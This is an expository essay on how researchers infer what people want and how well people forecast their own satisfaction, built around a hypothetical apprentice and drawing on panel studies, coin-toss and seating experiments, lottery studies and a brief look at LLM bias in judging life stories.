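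The students gave the percentage chance that they would take each job. Suppose Maya gives equal chances to a job paying $40,000 with fixed hours and one paying $38,000 with the option of going part-time. The option is worth $2,000 a year to her, or 5% of the higher salary. On average, students would give up 5.1% of their pay for this option, with women giving up 7.3% and men 1%. They would also give up an average of 2.8% to lower their yearly risk of being fired by one percentage point.

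About four years later, Wiswall and Zafar invited 115 of the students to a follow-up survey. Seventy replied, of whom 59 were working. Those who had shown a stronger dislike of long hours now worked less, by about four hours a week for each standard deviation of dislike. Students who had cared less about flexibility were less likely to have it. All six of the features that Wiswall and Zafar checked showed the expected relationship, but only four of the relationships were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

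With only 59 people, the effect sizes are uncertain, but the students' answers clearly helped predict what they would go on to do. It is less clear that the answers showed what would suit them. A student who overestimates how much she will enjoy flexible hours may take a flexible job at twenty-five and be disappointed by it, yet her choice would still confirm the prediction. Long hours are also fairly easy for a student to imagine, whereas Maya has much less to go on when she imagines being able to hear what is wrong with a violin.

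### Ranking a residency and expecting to be happy there

After medical school, most American students spend three to seven years as residents, training in a specialty such as surgery or paediatrics. Residency is one of the closest real equivalents to Maya's apprenticeship. Students visit programmes, think about them for months and submit a ranking. The matching system then assigns places in a way that gives students almost no reason to rank dishonestly.

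*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of 561 students who had submitted their programme rankings but did not yet know where they were going. For each of their top four programmes, the students predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day and how satisfied they would be with their lives. They also rated nine features of the programme, including its prestige and how much it would suit their partner.

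If students had simply ranked programmes by how happy they expected to be, each feature would have mattered as much for the ranking as for expected happiness. In fact, the weights differed widely. In this table, 1 is the average weight of the nine features:

| Feature | Weight in the ranking | Weight in expected daily happiness | Weight in expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
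| Suits partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

If two programmes differed only in prestige, by 20 points on a 100-point scale, students would rank the more prestigious one higher 62% of the time, but they would be no more likely to expect to be happier there than at the other.

The students might have been accepting a few unhappy years in residency for the sake of a happier career. To check, Benjamin and his co-authors also asked how happy they expected to be in their first ten years of practice, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. Even when these periods were combined with residency, the weights weren't close to those in the rankings. Bad forecasts can't explain the gap either, because the comparison uses the happiness the students expected, accurate or not. They seem to have wanted some things for reasons other than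 their own happiness, such as a partner's wishes.

Fewer than one in five of the students contacted completed the survey, so the exact weights may not hold for other medical students. Those who completed it had just made their choice and had some reason to make their predictions agree with it, so the true gap between choices and predictions may be larger. Despite the different weights, rankings and predictions often agreed about which of two programmes was better.

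The wording of a question about life stories therefore matters. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Some readers might have chosen the other story if asked in which life they would be happier. Maya could sincerely say that she would prefer the workshop but be happier at home.

### Whether an LLM inherits readers' mistakes

The most serious objection to life stories is that readers judge the story rather than the experience of living it. "She spent two years sharpening tools" and "A cellist wept when she heard the instrument" each take about three seconds to read, but in the apprentice's life the first fills nearly 4,000 hours and the second an afternoon. Asking the same question again four weeks later doesn't reveal this mistake, because a reader can underestimate the sharpening both times.

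A researcher could look for the mistake by giving the stories to people who have lived something similar. If former apprentices chose the instrument maker's life much less often than beginners did, the story probably leaves out something important. The sample would need to include apprentices who quit, since the work is more likely to have suited those who stayed. Even then, their years at the bench may have changed what they want as well as what they know.

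An LLM may have an advantage over ordinary readers here because its training text includes obituaries, novels and online discussions of career regret, some by people who had lived through what they described. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that such writing may sometimes reveal more about what people want than their behaviour does, because temptation and inattention affect behaviour.

But their study judges GPT-5.4 by how closely it matches readers. *Is Money Overrated?* (Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião, 2026) proposes that people overestimate how much income adds to their satisfaction. If so, an LLM would score better by repeating this mistake than by correcting it. GPT-5.4 valued longevity more highly relative to income than people did, but the comparison with readers can't show whether it was correcting their mistake or making one of its own.

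GPT-5.4 has some faults that didn't come from the people in the study. When it answered immediately, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Because the order was random, this effect largely cancels out over thousands of pairs, but it could decide the answer to a single question about Maya.

Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that LLMs may be reproducing people's biases, and suggest testing the models on problems where the best answer is known and people often get it wrong. Jen's biography could be one such test. An LLM that rated her life lower because of five extra pleasant years would be making the same mistake as the human readers. For six years at a workbench, nobody knows the right rating. The nearest substitute is to record what people expect from such years and ask them again afterwards.

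## Forecasts of satisfaction compared with reports years later

Since 1984, interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel have asked a representative sample of the population every year how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10. From 1991 to 2004 they also asked each year, "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" Many respondents were still taking part five years later, so researchers can compare their forecasts with the satisfaction they then reported.

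In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2017, journal version 2019), Odermatt and Stutzer used these answers to study widowhood, unemployment, disability, marriage, separation and divorce. For each event, they compared the forecast people made in their first interview afterwards with their life satisfaction five years later. These people had already lived with the change for up to a year, an advantage over Maya, who has to forecast before she leaves.

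### Asking about the future without naming the event

Neither question mentions the event. If an interviewer asked a new widow how satisfied she would be five years after her husband's death, the wording would draw her attention to the death, and she might give it too much weight. With the German question, she chooses what to imagine about her future life. She may still think about her husband, but the wording doesn't prompt her to.

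People also differ in how hopeful they are. Young people tend to expect too much of the next five years and old people too little. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore compared each person's forecasts and current satisfaction with the same person's answers from more than three years before the event. They also adjusted for age, year, region and other circumstances. On average, newly widowed people forecast a satisfaction of 5.80, while people widowed five years earlier reported 6.84. The adjustments reduced this gap from 1.04 points to 0.634.

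The adjusted figures measure how much an event adds to a person's usual error. At twenty-six, Maya would probably already be too optimistic, and any error about the apprenticeship would add to that.

### Results for six events

In the first year after a partner's death, people's life satisfaction was 1.241 points below their earlier level. They forecast that it would be 0.617 points below in five years, but by then it was 0.017 points above:

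Error: −0.617 − 0.017 = −0.634

Share of the recovery they had not foreseen: −0.634 ÷ (−1.241 − 0.017) = 0.50

The error was 0.629 points in Odermatt and Stutzer's 2015 version, which also drew on more than 180,000 yearly observations, so the result hardly changed in revision. The table below gives the 2017 figures for all six events, with a separate row for people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed. A negative error means people were too pessimistic.

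| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years on | Satisfaction five years on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Unemployment after a closure | −1.083 | −0.630 | −0.136 | −0.494 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 |
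| Separation | −0.598 | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 |
| Divorce | −0.266 | +0.104 | −0.035 | +0.139 |

Adaptation is the fading of a person's response to a change as they get used to it. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people always drift back to their own normal level of happiness. Widowed people returned to theirs within about three years, but people who had become disabled or lost their jobs recovered only partly, even though some of those who lost their jobs had since found work.

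The errors for widowhood and unemployment are the most reliable. The closures help to rule out the possibility that the unemployment error arises because people who are turning gloomy are more likely to lose their jobs. Cheerful and gloomy workers alike lose their jobs in a closure, and the error after closures was more than twice as large. The error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people who had given both a forecast and a later report. They found no systematic error for separation and divorce. People who had just left a partner were far less satisfied than before but correctly expected to recover, so people sometimes foresee adaptation.

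### Unforeseen adaptation or unforeseen luck

A widow might forecast too low because she doesn't expect to get used to living alone, or because she doesn't expect to meet someone new. Odermatt and Stutzer separate the two possibilities in an equation:

Error = α[U(C, S₀) − U(C, S₅)] + (p′ − p) × U(c, S₅) + αp′[U(c, S₀) − U(c, S₅)]

U is satisfaction. C is the person's present situation, and c is a change that may come later. S₀ and S₅ are her tastes now and in five years, and α is the share of her adaptation that she doesn't foresee. She gives the change a probability of p′, and p is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't.

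Suppose Maya takes the apprenticeship and spends her first winter alone. Her life is worth 4 to her now, and would be worth 6 in five years even without friends, because she would get used to it. Close friends would add 3 points by her present tastes and 2 by her later ones. She foresees only half of her adaptation, and thinks she has a 20% chance of making close friends. She then makes some:

Getting used to being alone: 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1

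Making friends after all: (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −1.6

Valuing those friends by her present tastes: 0.5 × 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.1

The total is −2.5. She forecast 5.5 and ended up at 8, mostly because she was wrong about the friends.

If she had made no friends, the middle line would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the total would be −0.5. Her forecast would still be too low, even though she had been too hopeful about making friends. In this model only unforeseen adaptation can produce that result, and Odermatt and Stutzer used the same reasoning to test for it. They looked at people whose situation had not changed after five years, because these people can't have been too pessimistic about whether it would change. Those who were still widowed had underestimated their satisfaction by 0.627 points, and those who were still disabled by 0.323. People who stayed married had been slightly too optimistic, but the difference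 was no longer statistically significant. The few who stayed unemployed never got used to it, and if anything had overestimated their satisfaction.

This is good evidence that widowed people underestimate how well they will adapt, but the test accounts for only one kind of luck, remarriage. A widow who never remarries may still see more of her grandchildren than she expected, and her pleasure in them would show up in the equation as adaptation.

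Her standards might also have changed instead of her satisfaction, so that she now gives a 7 to what she once would have called a 6. In some interviews people rated the previous year from memory, presumably by their current standards. For widowhood and unemployment, these ratings did not differ significantly from the ones people had given at the time, which suggests that their standards had stayed much the same. People also did not seem to be giving the answers they thought an interviewer wanted to hear, since they filled in about a third of the questionnaires privately and the errors in those were at least as large.

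### Forecasts about something people chose

Buying a home would be a better comparison for Maya's decision than being widowed, because it is expensive, hard to undo, and something people choose and look forward to. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2022) applies the same method to 839 tenants who moved because they had bought a home.

In the last four months before moving, home buyers forecast that in five years their satisfaction would be 0.359 points above its usual level. Four to five years after the move it was 0.105 points above that level, so they had overestimated by 0.254 points. Forecasts made in the first four months after the move were too high by 0.302 points, and those made five to twelve months after it were still too high by 0.201.

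The mistake came mainly from buyers who put a relatively high value on income, success and being able to buy things, while the others made no significant error. Odermatt and Stutzer also describe a 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, in which students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories. The students gave far more weight to the buildings than to the people they would live with, but the people later mattered more to their happiness. idw's *Happiness research* (2019), a release about the German study, adds that people adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances. If that holds for Maya, she is more likely to overrate a sunny room above the workshop than the company of her friends.

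People can overestimate how much a decision will increase their satisfaction and still be right that it will increase. Home buyers were more satisfied five years after moving than they had been well before the move, although less satisfied than they had predicted, so they may have been right to buy.

Experience might improve such forecasts, and the 2015 version tested this by comparing people who married or lost a job for the second time with those who did so for the first. The second-timers' errors were smaller by 0.258 points for marriage and 0.089 points for unemployment. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 173 of the 1,769 newly married people had been married before, so the result is weak evidence that people learn to forecast better.

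### Laboratory forecasts and how people read the question

Psychologists had been studying such mistakes for years as errors in affective forecasting, or predicting one's own feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe an "impact bias", in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. One cause is focalism, the tendency to forget how much else will be going on. Another is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of an event, especially a bad one.

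In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they are, with no mention of the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people misread the first question as asking how they would feel about the event. They tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. Supporters of Barack Obama and of John McCain both predicted stronger reactions to an Obama victory than they reported when asked afterwards how happy they were in general. But when they were asked how happy they were about the result, the predictions of McCain's supporters proved almost exactly right, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

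In a second study, at least three-quarters of the people who were asked how happy they would be in general said they had taken the question to be about the election. In a third study, students who got worse exam grades than they expected had overestimated the effect on their general happiness by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. The error was 0.63 points when the researchers first asked students how they would feel about the grade itself, which made it clear that the next question was about something else.

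Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues' review of earlier research had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine, Lench and colleagues responded with *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), pointing out that the general question still produced the largest errors after Wilson and Gilbert's corrections. They also ran a new experiment in which people read about a child's death. Readers felt about as bad immediately afterwards as others had predicted, but much less bad after a neutral two-minute video.

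Levine and colleagues agree with the other side that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but say that the usual wording exaggerates the error. The German question avoids that wording, yet widowed and unemployed people still forecast lower satisfaction than they later report, so wording can't be the whole explanation. A researcher should still ask Maya separately how much she will miss her friends when she thinks of them and how satisfied she will be with her life, because she may predict the first well but not the second.

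### Getting the order right

Maya's forecasts could be wrong and still rank her two options correctly. If she forecasts a satisfaction of 9 for the workshop and 7 for home, and the true figures are 7 and 6, both forecasts are too high but the order is right. But if she would get used to the pleasures of the workshop and not to those of her friends' company, the true figures might be 6 and 6.5, and her forecasts would favor the wrong option.

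Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, measured both kinds of accuracy over a week. Every evening, 209 people predicted their feelings for the next day on a scale from 0 to 100. They overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 to 3 points on average. People who generally forecast 10 points more than others went on to report 8 or 9 points more. But when someone forecast a day 10 points better than her usual, it turned out only about 3 points better. The forecasts therefore separated cheerful people from gloomy ones much better than they separated one person's good days from her bad ones. Maya needs the harder comparison, between two possible futures for the same person, and she needs it over years instead of a day.

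*Using emotion to guide decisions* looked at larger choices, including how medical students rank residency programmes. People predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than the frequency or duration, and said they relied most on intensity. Relying on intensity may serve them well for a single event, but in a six-year apprenticeship, how often Maya misses her friends may matter more than how much it hurts when she does.

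### Expecting one's tastes to stay the same

A forecast based on today's tastes will be wrong if those tastes change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages expect to change less in the future than they have in the past, which they called the "end of history illusion". They asked thousands of adults aged 18 to 68 about either the past ten years or the next ten. They then compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. The younger people predicted less change in their personality, values and favourites, including their best friend, than the older people remembered.

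One objection is that people may remember more change than took place. The researchers checked this against an American panel study that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the remembered ones. This supports the finding for personality, but the researchers had no such check for friends or hobbies.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made the more basic objection that a sensible forecaster may predict no change while knowing that change is likely. Suppose everyone's best friend has a 60% chance of still being their best friend in ten years. Everyone should then predict that the friend will stay the same, and 40% will be wrong even though they are under no illusion. Similarly, with ratings, if Maya's love of her home town will either rise or fall by 2 points, and she can't tell which, her best forecast is no change.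 This objection doesn't apply to the German results, because Odermatt and Stutzer averaged errors in both directions, so unpredictable rises and falls would cancel out.

Another of Quoidbach's results is harder to explain as sensible guessing. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by their favourite band of ten years ago. Someone who allowed for the chance of losing interest should offer less for the future concert. But these were hypothetical payments for concerts, so they are weak evidence of how far people misjudge their future friendships.

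### Using somebody else's experience

Maya could also ask someone who has already done it instead of relying on her own forecast. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who knew only how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with the man made predictions about twice as accurate as those who had seen his photograph and profile. Yet most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

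The method works when two people's experiences of the same thing differ less than a person's forecast differs from her own experience. That is plausible for five minutes with the same man. Over years, people differ more. Life satisfaction in the German sample has a standard deviation of about 1.76 points, which gives the typical gap between two randomly chosen people:

√2 × 1.76 = 2.5

Averaging many people's reports would reduce the typical error to about 1.8, but no further, because Maya may not be an average person. Former apprentices are probably more alike than the German population as a whole, so their reports should be more accurate than this. It is unknown whether they would be more accurate than Maya's own forecast. We can't tell from the table, because its errors are group averages in which many larger individual errors cancel out.

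The trade would also need to have stayed much the same, and the reports would need to include people who quit and draw on more than memory. None of this was a concern with the speed dates, because the man hardly changed between dates and each woman gave her rating immediately.

Adjusting Maya's forecast by the average error in other people's forecasts may be better than relying on their satisfaction scores. Suppose researchers had recorded apprentices' forecasts when they left home, and found that their satisfaction six years later was on average 0.5 points lower than forecast. Maya could then subtract half a point from her own forecast, which reflects what she knows about herself. This would work only if apprentices tend to make the same mistake, but their lives wouldn't have to turn out alike. Nobody seems to have collected such records for instrument makers. A simpler step is to ask Maya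 to think about what she has got used to before. Odermatt and Stutzer cite experiments by Peter Ubel and colleagues in which reflecting on adaptation reduced people's errors about living with a disability or in a sunnier climate.

### Choosing to be less satisfied

Even a perfect forecast of Maya's life satisfaction might not show which life she prefers. When ranking residencies, medical students gave prestige and a partner's wishes more weight than their own expected happiness would justify. In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. People usually gave the same answer to both questions. When their answers differed, they often also cared about something else, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or their family's happiness.

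Suppose Maya stays because an old friend is seriously ill. She expects her satisfaction to be 6 at home and 8 at the workshop, and five years later she reports a 6. She knew what she was giving up and may be glad she stayed, even though a researcher who looked only at satisfaction would say she chose the worse option. If she had expected a 9 at home and reported a 6, staying would look much more like a mistake.

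The researcher can tell these cases apart by recording Maya's choice, her forecast and her later report, and by asking whether she would choose the same again. Her life satisfaction is then evidence of whether she understood what she was choosing, and she can still give weight to other things when she ranks her options. Her forecast of 8 for the workshop remains untested because she never went. Panels can't show what any one person would have reported after choosing differently, but a study in which a coin toss helped people decide on major changes comes closer to showing this for a group.

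## Experiments that change real lives

In January 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?" or "Should I move?", and the site tossed a simulated coin. Depending on the result, it told them either to make the change within two months or to leave things alone for at least that long. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports on 22,511 usable tosses. Participants completed 13,935 follow-up surveys after two months and 8,159 after six months.

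People who had not taken part rated how important each decision was. The important ones included quitting a job, breaking up, going back to school and having a child. On these, about 56% of people's actions matched the coin. Someone who ignores a coin will match it half the time, so if *c* is the share of people who do whatever it tells them:

*c* + ½ × (1 − *c*) = 0.56, which gives *c* = 0.12

Levitt's own estimate, which adjusts for age, income and other differences, is 0.11, which means that roughly one person in nine let the coin settle an important decision.

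### From a coin toss to an effect on happiness

After six months, people who had made an important change were about 1 point happier on a ten-point scale than people who hadn't. This doesn't show that the change made them happier, because those who changed were also younger and less likely to be married, and probably differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The coin gets around this, because chance alone decided who got heads. But most people ignored it, so a plain comparison of heads with tails greatly understates what a change does to the people who make it. Levitt therefore used the toss as an instrument, meaning something random that influences a decision and affects the outcome only through that decision:

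Effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, heads raised the share who changed by 11.2 percentage points. The published effect on happiness is 2.15 points, which implies that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than people who got tails:

0.241 ÷ 0.112 = 2.15

The table shows the results at six months. The last column, calculated from Levitt's standard errors, gives the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data.

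| Decision | Extra share who changed after heads | Effect of changing on happiness | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Breaking up | 16 points | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Going back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Moving | 9 points | +3.2 | −2.3 to 8.6 |
| Less important decisions | 30 points | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

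Going back to school and moving are the closest to Maya's decision, but we can learn little from either result. At two months the coin had hardly affected who moved, so the formula divided by a number close to zero and gave an estimated effect of 56 points on a ten-point scale. For all important decisions together, the estimated effect at two months was 0.6 points, with a range that included zero.

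### Why undecided people should not have gained

If Maya has weighed everything correctly and still can't choose, the workshop and home must be worth about the same to her. If a coin sent a hundred people like her to workshops and kept another hundred at home, the two groups should end up equally well off on average. But in Levitt's study, the undecided people whom the coin pushed into a change were happier than those it didn't, and Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

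That conclusion assumes they were deciding based on their own happiness. A man who is torn about leaving his girlfriend may expect to be happier alone but stay because he doesn't want to hurt her. If he leaves because of the coin toss and is happier six months later, that doesn't show that staying would have been a mistake.

The answers to Levitt's other questions partly address this. At two months, people also said whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would decide the same way again, with answers scored from 0 to 1. Making an important change raised the first score by 0.46 and the second by 0.29. So people who made a change because of the coin toss approved of it and also felt better later, although they gave that approval after only two months.

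Across all decisions, people's happiness at two months correlated only weakly (0.10) with whether they would decide the same way again. For important decisions, the average score on deciding the same way again was 0.89, so nearly everyone stood by their choice. Bykvist's philosopher would also have stood by his, because he would come to prefer whichever life he chose.

### How far to trust the estimate

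Levitt recruited largely through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and the participants were mostly young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consult a coin toss about decisions as serious as whether to end a marriage. Levitt accepts that the coin would probably sway a random sample of people less. It is harder to say whether other people would also gain less happiness from a change. They might, because people who turn to a coin may be unusually slow to leave bad situations and so have more to gain from leaving.

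Missing replies are a bigger worry. At six months Levitt had 36 surveys for every 100 tosses, partly because the study closed before 3,655 people were due their second one. This does no harm if the heads group and the tails group lose the same kinds of people. But imagine 200 people who got tails, half of them at 8 on the happiness scale and half at 5. If 36 from each half reply, their average is 6.5. Now imagine 200 equally happy people who got heads, of whom 42 of the happy ones and 30 of the unhappy ones reply:

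(42 × 8 + 30 × 5) ÷ 72 = 6.75

The gap of 0.25 is as large as the one behind Levitt's whole estimate, yet the coin has made nobody happier.

Levitt checked for this pattern using reports from friends and relatives, whom about 30% of participants had named before tossing the coin. Among participants described as happier than average, 77% of those who got heads replied at six months, compared with 75% of those who got tails. Among the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. These small differences are reassuring, but their standard errors are 5 and 7 points, so a shift of six points each way would be hard to rule out.

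The friends' answers were also a check on participants' honesty. At two months, 61% of participants said they had followed the coin toss on an important decision, while their friends' answers put the figure at 57%. By six months that gap had disappeared. Friends also reported about the same difference in happiness between people who had made a change and people who hadn't as the participants did, so those who changed were probably not just exaggerating their happiness to the researcher.

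Friends could not check whether the toss affected happiness other than by changing what people did. If getting heads made everyone happier by 0.1 points, whatever they then did, dividing by 0.112 would make this look like an effect of 0.9 points.

Even a perfectly reliable result would describe only the first six months. At that point, Maya would still have a year and a half of sharpening tools left. Levitt can't easily extend the study, because participants can now read about its purpose and findings.

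### Friends who sat next to each other by chance

Experimenters can decide who meets whom, though they can't assign friends. In a study that the psychologists Back, Schmukle and Egloff reported in 2008, new university students took randomly assigned seats at a single introductory session. Students who had sat close together liked each other more a year later, as Giese, Stok and Renner (2020) recount in *Early social exposure and later affiliation processes within an evolving social network*.

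Rohrer, Keller and Elwert (*Proximity can induce diverse friendships*, 2021) tested the idea on a far larger scale. In 182 Hungarian classrooms, they randomly assigned pupils to share two-person desks in mathematics, literature and grammar for five months. After the term, 2,996 pupils named up to five best friends in their class. Sharing a desk raised the chance that two pupils named each other from 15.3% to 22.3%, an increase of 7 percentage points (95% range 4.6 to 9.4). About 10% of pupils named nobody. When Rohrer and colleagues filled in those answers in the way least favourable to their theory, the increase was still 4 points.

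On these figures, about three in ten of the friendships between deskmates formed or survived because of the seating plan:

7.0 ÷ 22.3 = 0.31

The pupils already knew each other well, so some of the effect may come from keeping up old friendships that would otherwise have lapsed. The effect of sharing a desk was 13 points for pairs of boys, 9 for pairs of girls, and only 2 for a boy and a girl.

Friendships that begin with an arranged introduction may not last. In *Short-term and long-term effects of a social network intervention on friendships*, Boda, Elmer and colleagues (2020) studied 226 engineering students in Switzerland. Ninety-nine of them had come to an introduction day before term, where the researchers put them into random groups of three to eight for several hours. Two months later, students reported 41 friendships with members of their own group, compared with an average of about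 25 if the same students had been randomly grouped in other ways. From the fifth month on, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by the fourteenth month only 19 of these friendships remained. Part of the fall was due to students leaving the course or no longer answering. At five months, group members still had more friends in common than expected, so a brief meeting may have led people into the same circle of friends even when they didn't stay friends with each other.

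Giese and colleagues saw a similar pattern among psychology students who had chosen whether to attend a welcome event. Those who went made more friends during the term but kept fewer of them. This is weaker evidence, because sociable people may be more likely to go to such events. Marmaros and Sacerdote (2006), however, found that long-term friendships grow out of chance meetings. Repeated contact may explain some of the disagreement, since students who share a staircase keep meeting, while students who met at an introduction day may not.

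These results make it harder to infer preferences from records of behaviour. If Maya's closest friend is the girl who sat beside her when Maya was eleven, the friendship is weak evidence that Maya would have chosen her over the others in the class, though it is much better evidence that Maya values her now. None of the seating studies measured whether people were glad to have the friends they made through chance seating.

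### Housing vouchers and lottery prizes

Two other kinds of experiment come closer to the length of Maya's apprenticeship. *Neighborhood Effects, Mental Illness and Criminal Behavior* describes how Moving to Opportunity, an American housing programme, randomly divided people from very poor neighbourhoods in five cities into three groups. One group remained eligible for public housing, another received a rent voucher to use anywhere, and the third received a voucher for a neighbourhood with little poverty. *Exploring the Connection between Social Housing and Employment*, a review, lists follow-up studies of 3,273 adults 10 to 15 years later. In 2012 the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues reported that moving to a less poor neighbourhood had improved adults' health and subjective well-being over that time, but had not made them more economically self-sufficient.

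The programme randomised the offer, and people could turn it down. To estimate the effect of moving from the effect of the offer, researchers have to do the same kind of division as Levitt and make the same assumption, that the offer matters only if people use it.

Lotteries assign money at random, so researchers don't have to. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 replies, a response rate of 69%. They compared players only with others who had the same chance of winning each prize. The covering letter didn't mention lotteries, so people had little reason to think about their winnings as they answered.

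| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

An effect of 0.037 standard deviations is about 0.07 points on the 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction. It is small, but Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that it faded, even among people who had won more than a decade earlier. The prizes had a smaller effect on satisfaction with friends than on satisfaction with money. Winning had no clear benefit for happiness, so a researcher who had asked only about happiness would have missed the lasting gain in life satisfaction.

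Lindqvist and colleagues also explain why small experiments tend to produce exaggerated estimates. When a study is imprecise, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so the significant results are mostly overestimates. An earlier Swedish study put the effect on mental health at 0.28 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.044, the highest value in Lindqvist and colleagues' own range, a significant result from a study as imprecise as the earlier one would be, on average, 6.7 times the true effect.

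The same reasoning applies to Levitt. Suppose an important change has a true effect of 1 point, about the raw difference between people who changed and people who didn't. An experiment as imprecise as Levitt's would then find a significant effect about a third of the time, and those significant estimates would average 1.7 points. This overestimation helps explain the estimate of 2.15 points, and makes the estimate of 5.2 points for quitting a job very hard to take at face value.

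### An average effect and one person's ranking

The difference between two randomised groups estimates the average effect, but it doesn't show who gained. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of people, and nobody can tell them apart. Here are two sets of invented scores that would produce identical results in an experiment:

| | Score at home | Score at the workshop | Effect of going |
|---|---|---|---|
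| **First possibility** | | | |
| Restless people | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Settled people | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| **Second possibility** | | | |
| Restless people | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Settled people | 8 | 5 | −3 |

Either way, half the people who stay score 4 and half score 8, while half the people who go score 5 and half score 9, so the average effect is +1. But under the second possibility, half of these people would be worse off at the workshop, and a larger experiment of the same kind would not reveal it.

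Asking people before the toss how happy they are would let the researcher estimate the effect for each kind separately. Levitt did this across all decisions and found that, at six months, changing had raised happiness by 1.0 points among people who started out less happy than average and by 0.3 among the rest. The ranges around those figures overlap heavily, though, and every further division leaves fewer people in each group, until a group of people just like Maya would include only her.

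Levitt's estimate also applies only to the one person in nine whom the coin swayed, which is an advantage for some purposes. Levitt (2016), in an earlier version of *Heads or Tails*, points out that forcing 500 randomly chosen couples to divorce would reveal little about whether divorce is right for a couple on the brink of it. Maya is in a similar position, so the people who followed the coin are a better guide for her than the average worker would be, but their outcomes still don't measure what she prefers.

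Even if a researcher knew exactly how much happier the workshop would make Maya, Maya might still rank home first for another reason, such as a sick friend. The experiment provides only one of the facts she needs to form an informed preference.

A better design would ask everyone which option they preferred, and how strongly, before assigning them one at random. If people who had leaned towards going gained more from going than people who had leaned towards staying, their early preferences would have contained information about what suited them. If both groups gained equally, a researcher would have less reason to trust what Maya says in her two hours.

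### What researchers may assign

Most of these experiments randomized a decision that somebody was already making without much reason. Teachers usually draw up seating plans, so Rohrer and colleagues replaced their plans with random ones. School districts, principals and teachers agreed to this in writing, and parents consented to the survey and the use of their children's records. Universities have to assign new students roommates, and a growing number of American universities now do so at random, according to *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (2024). Drawing lots is also a fair way to share out something scarce, such as housing vouchers.

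Deliberately keeping people apart is harder to justify. Giese and colleagues think it would be unacceptable to bar randomly chosen students from a welcome event, because those students might end up isolated. It would also be unethical to make Maya lose touch with her friends for six years to measure how much she minded.

For apprenticeships, the most defensible design is probably a lottery among qualified applicants when a workshop has too few places, since they all want to go and some must be turned down anyway. The difficulty is finding enough applicants. Suppose six years in a workshop raise life satisfaction by half a point, and satisfaction varies as much among applicants as it does in the German panel. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a researcher would need about 195 people in each group, even if every winner took the place and no loser found a place elsewhere. A coin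 toss that people are free to ignore is gentler, but if it changed the decisions of only 11% of them, as in Levitt's study, each group would need about 15,500 people. Far fewer people than that want to become violin makers, so the researcher would have to combine many trades and hope that they resemble one another.

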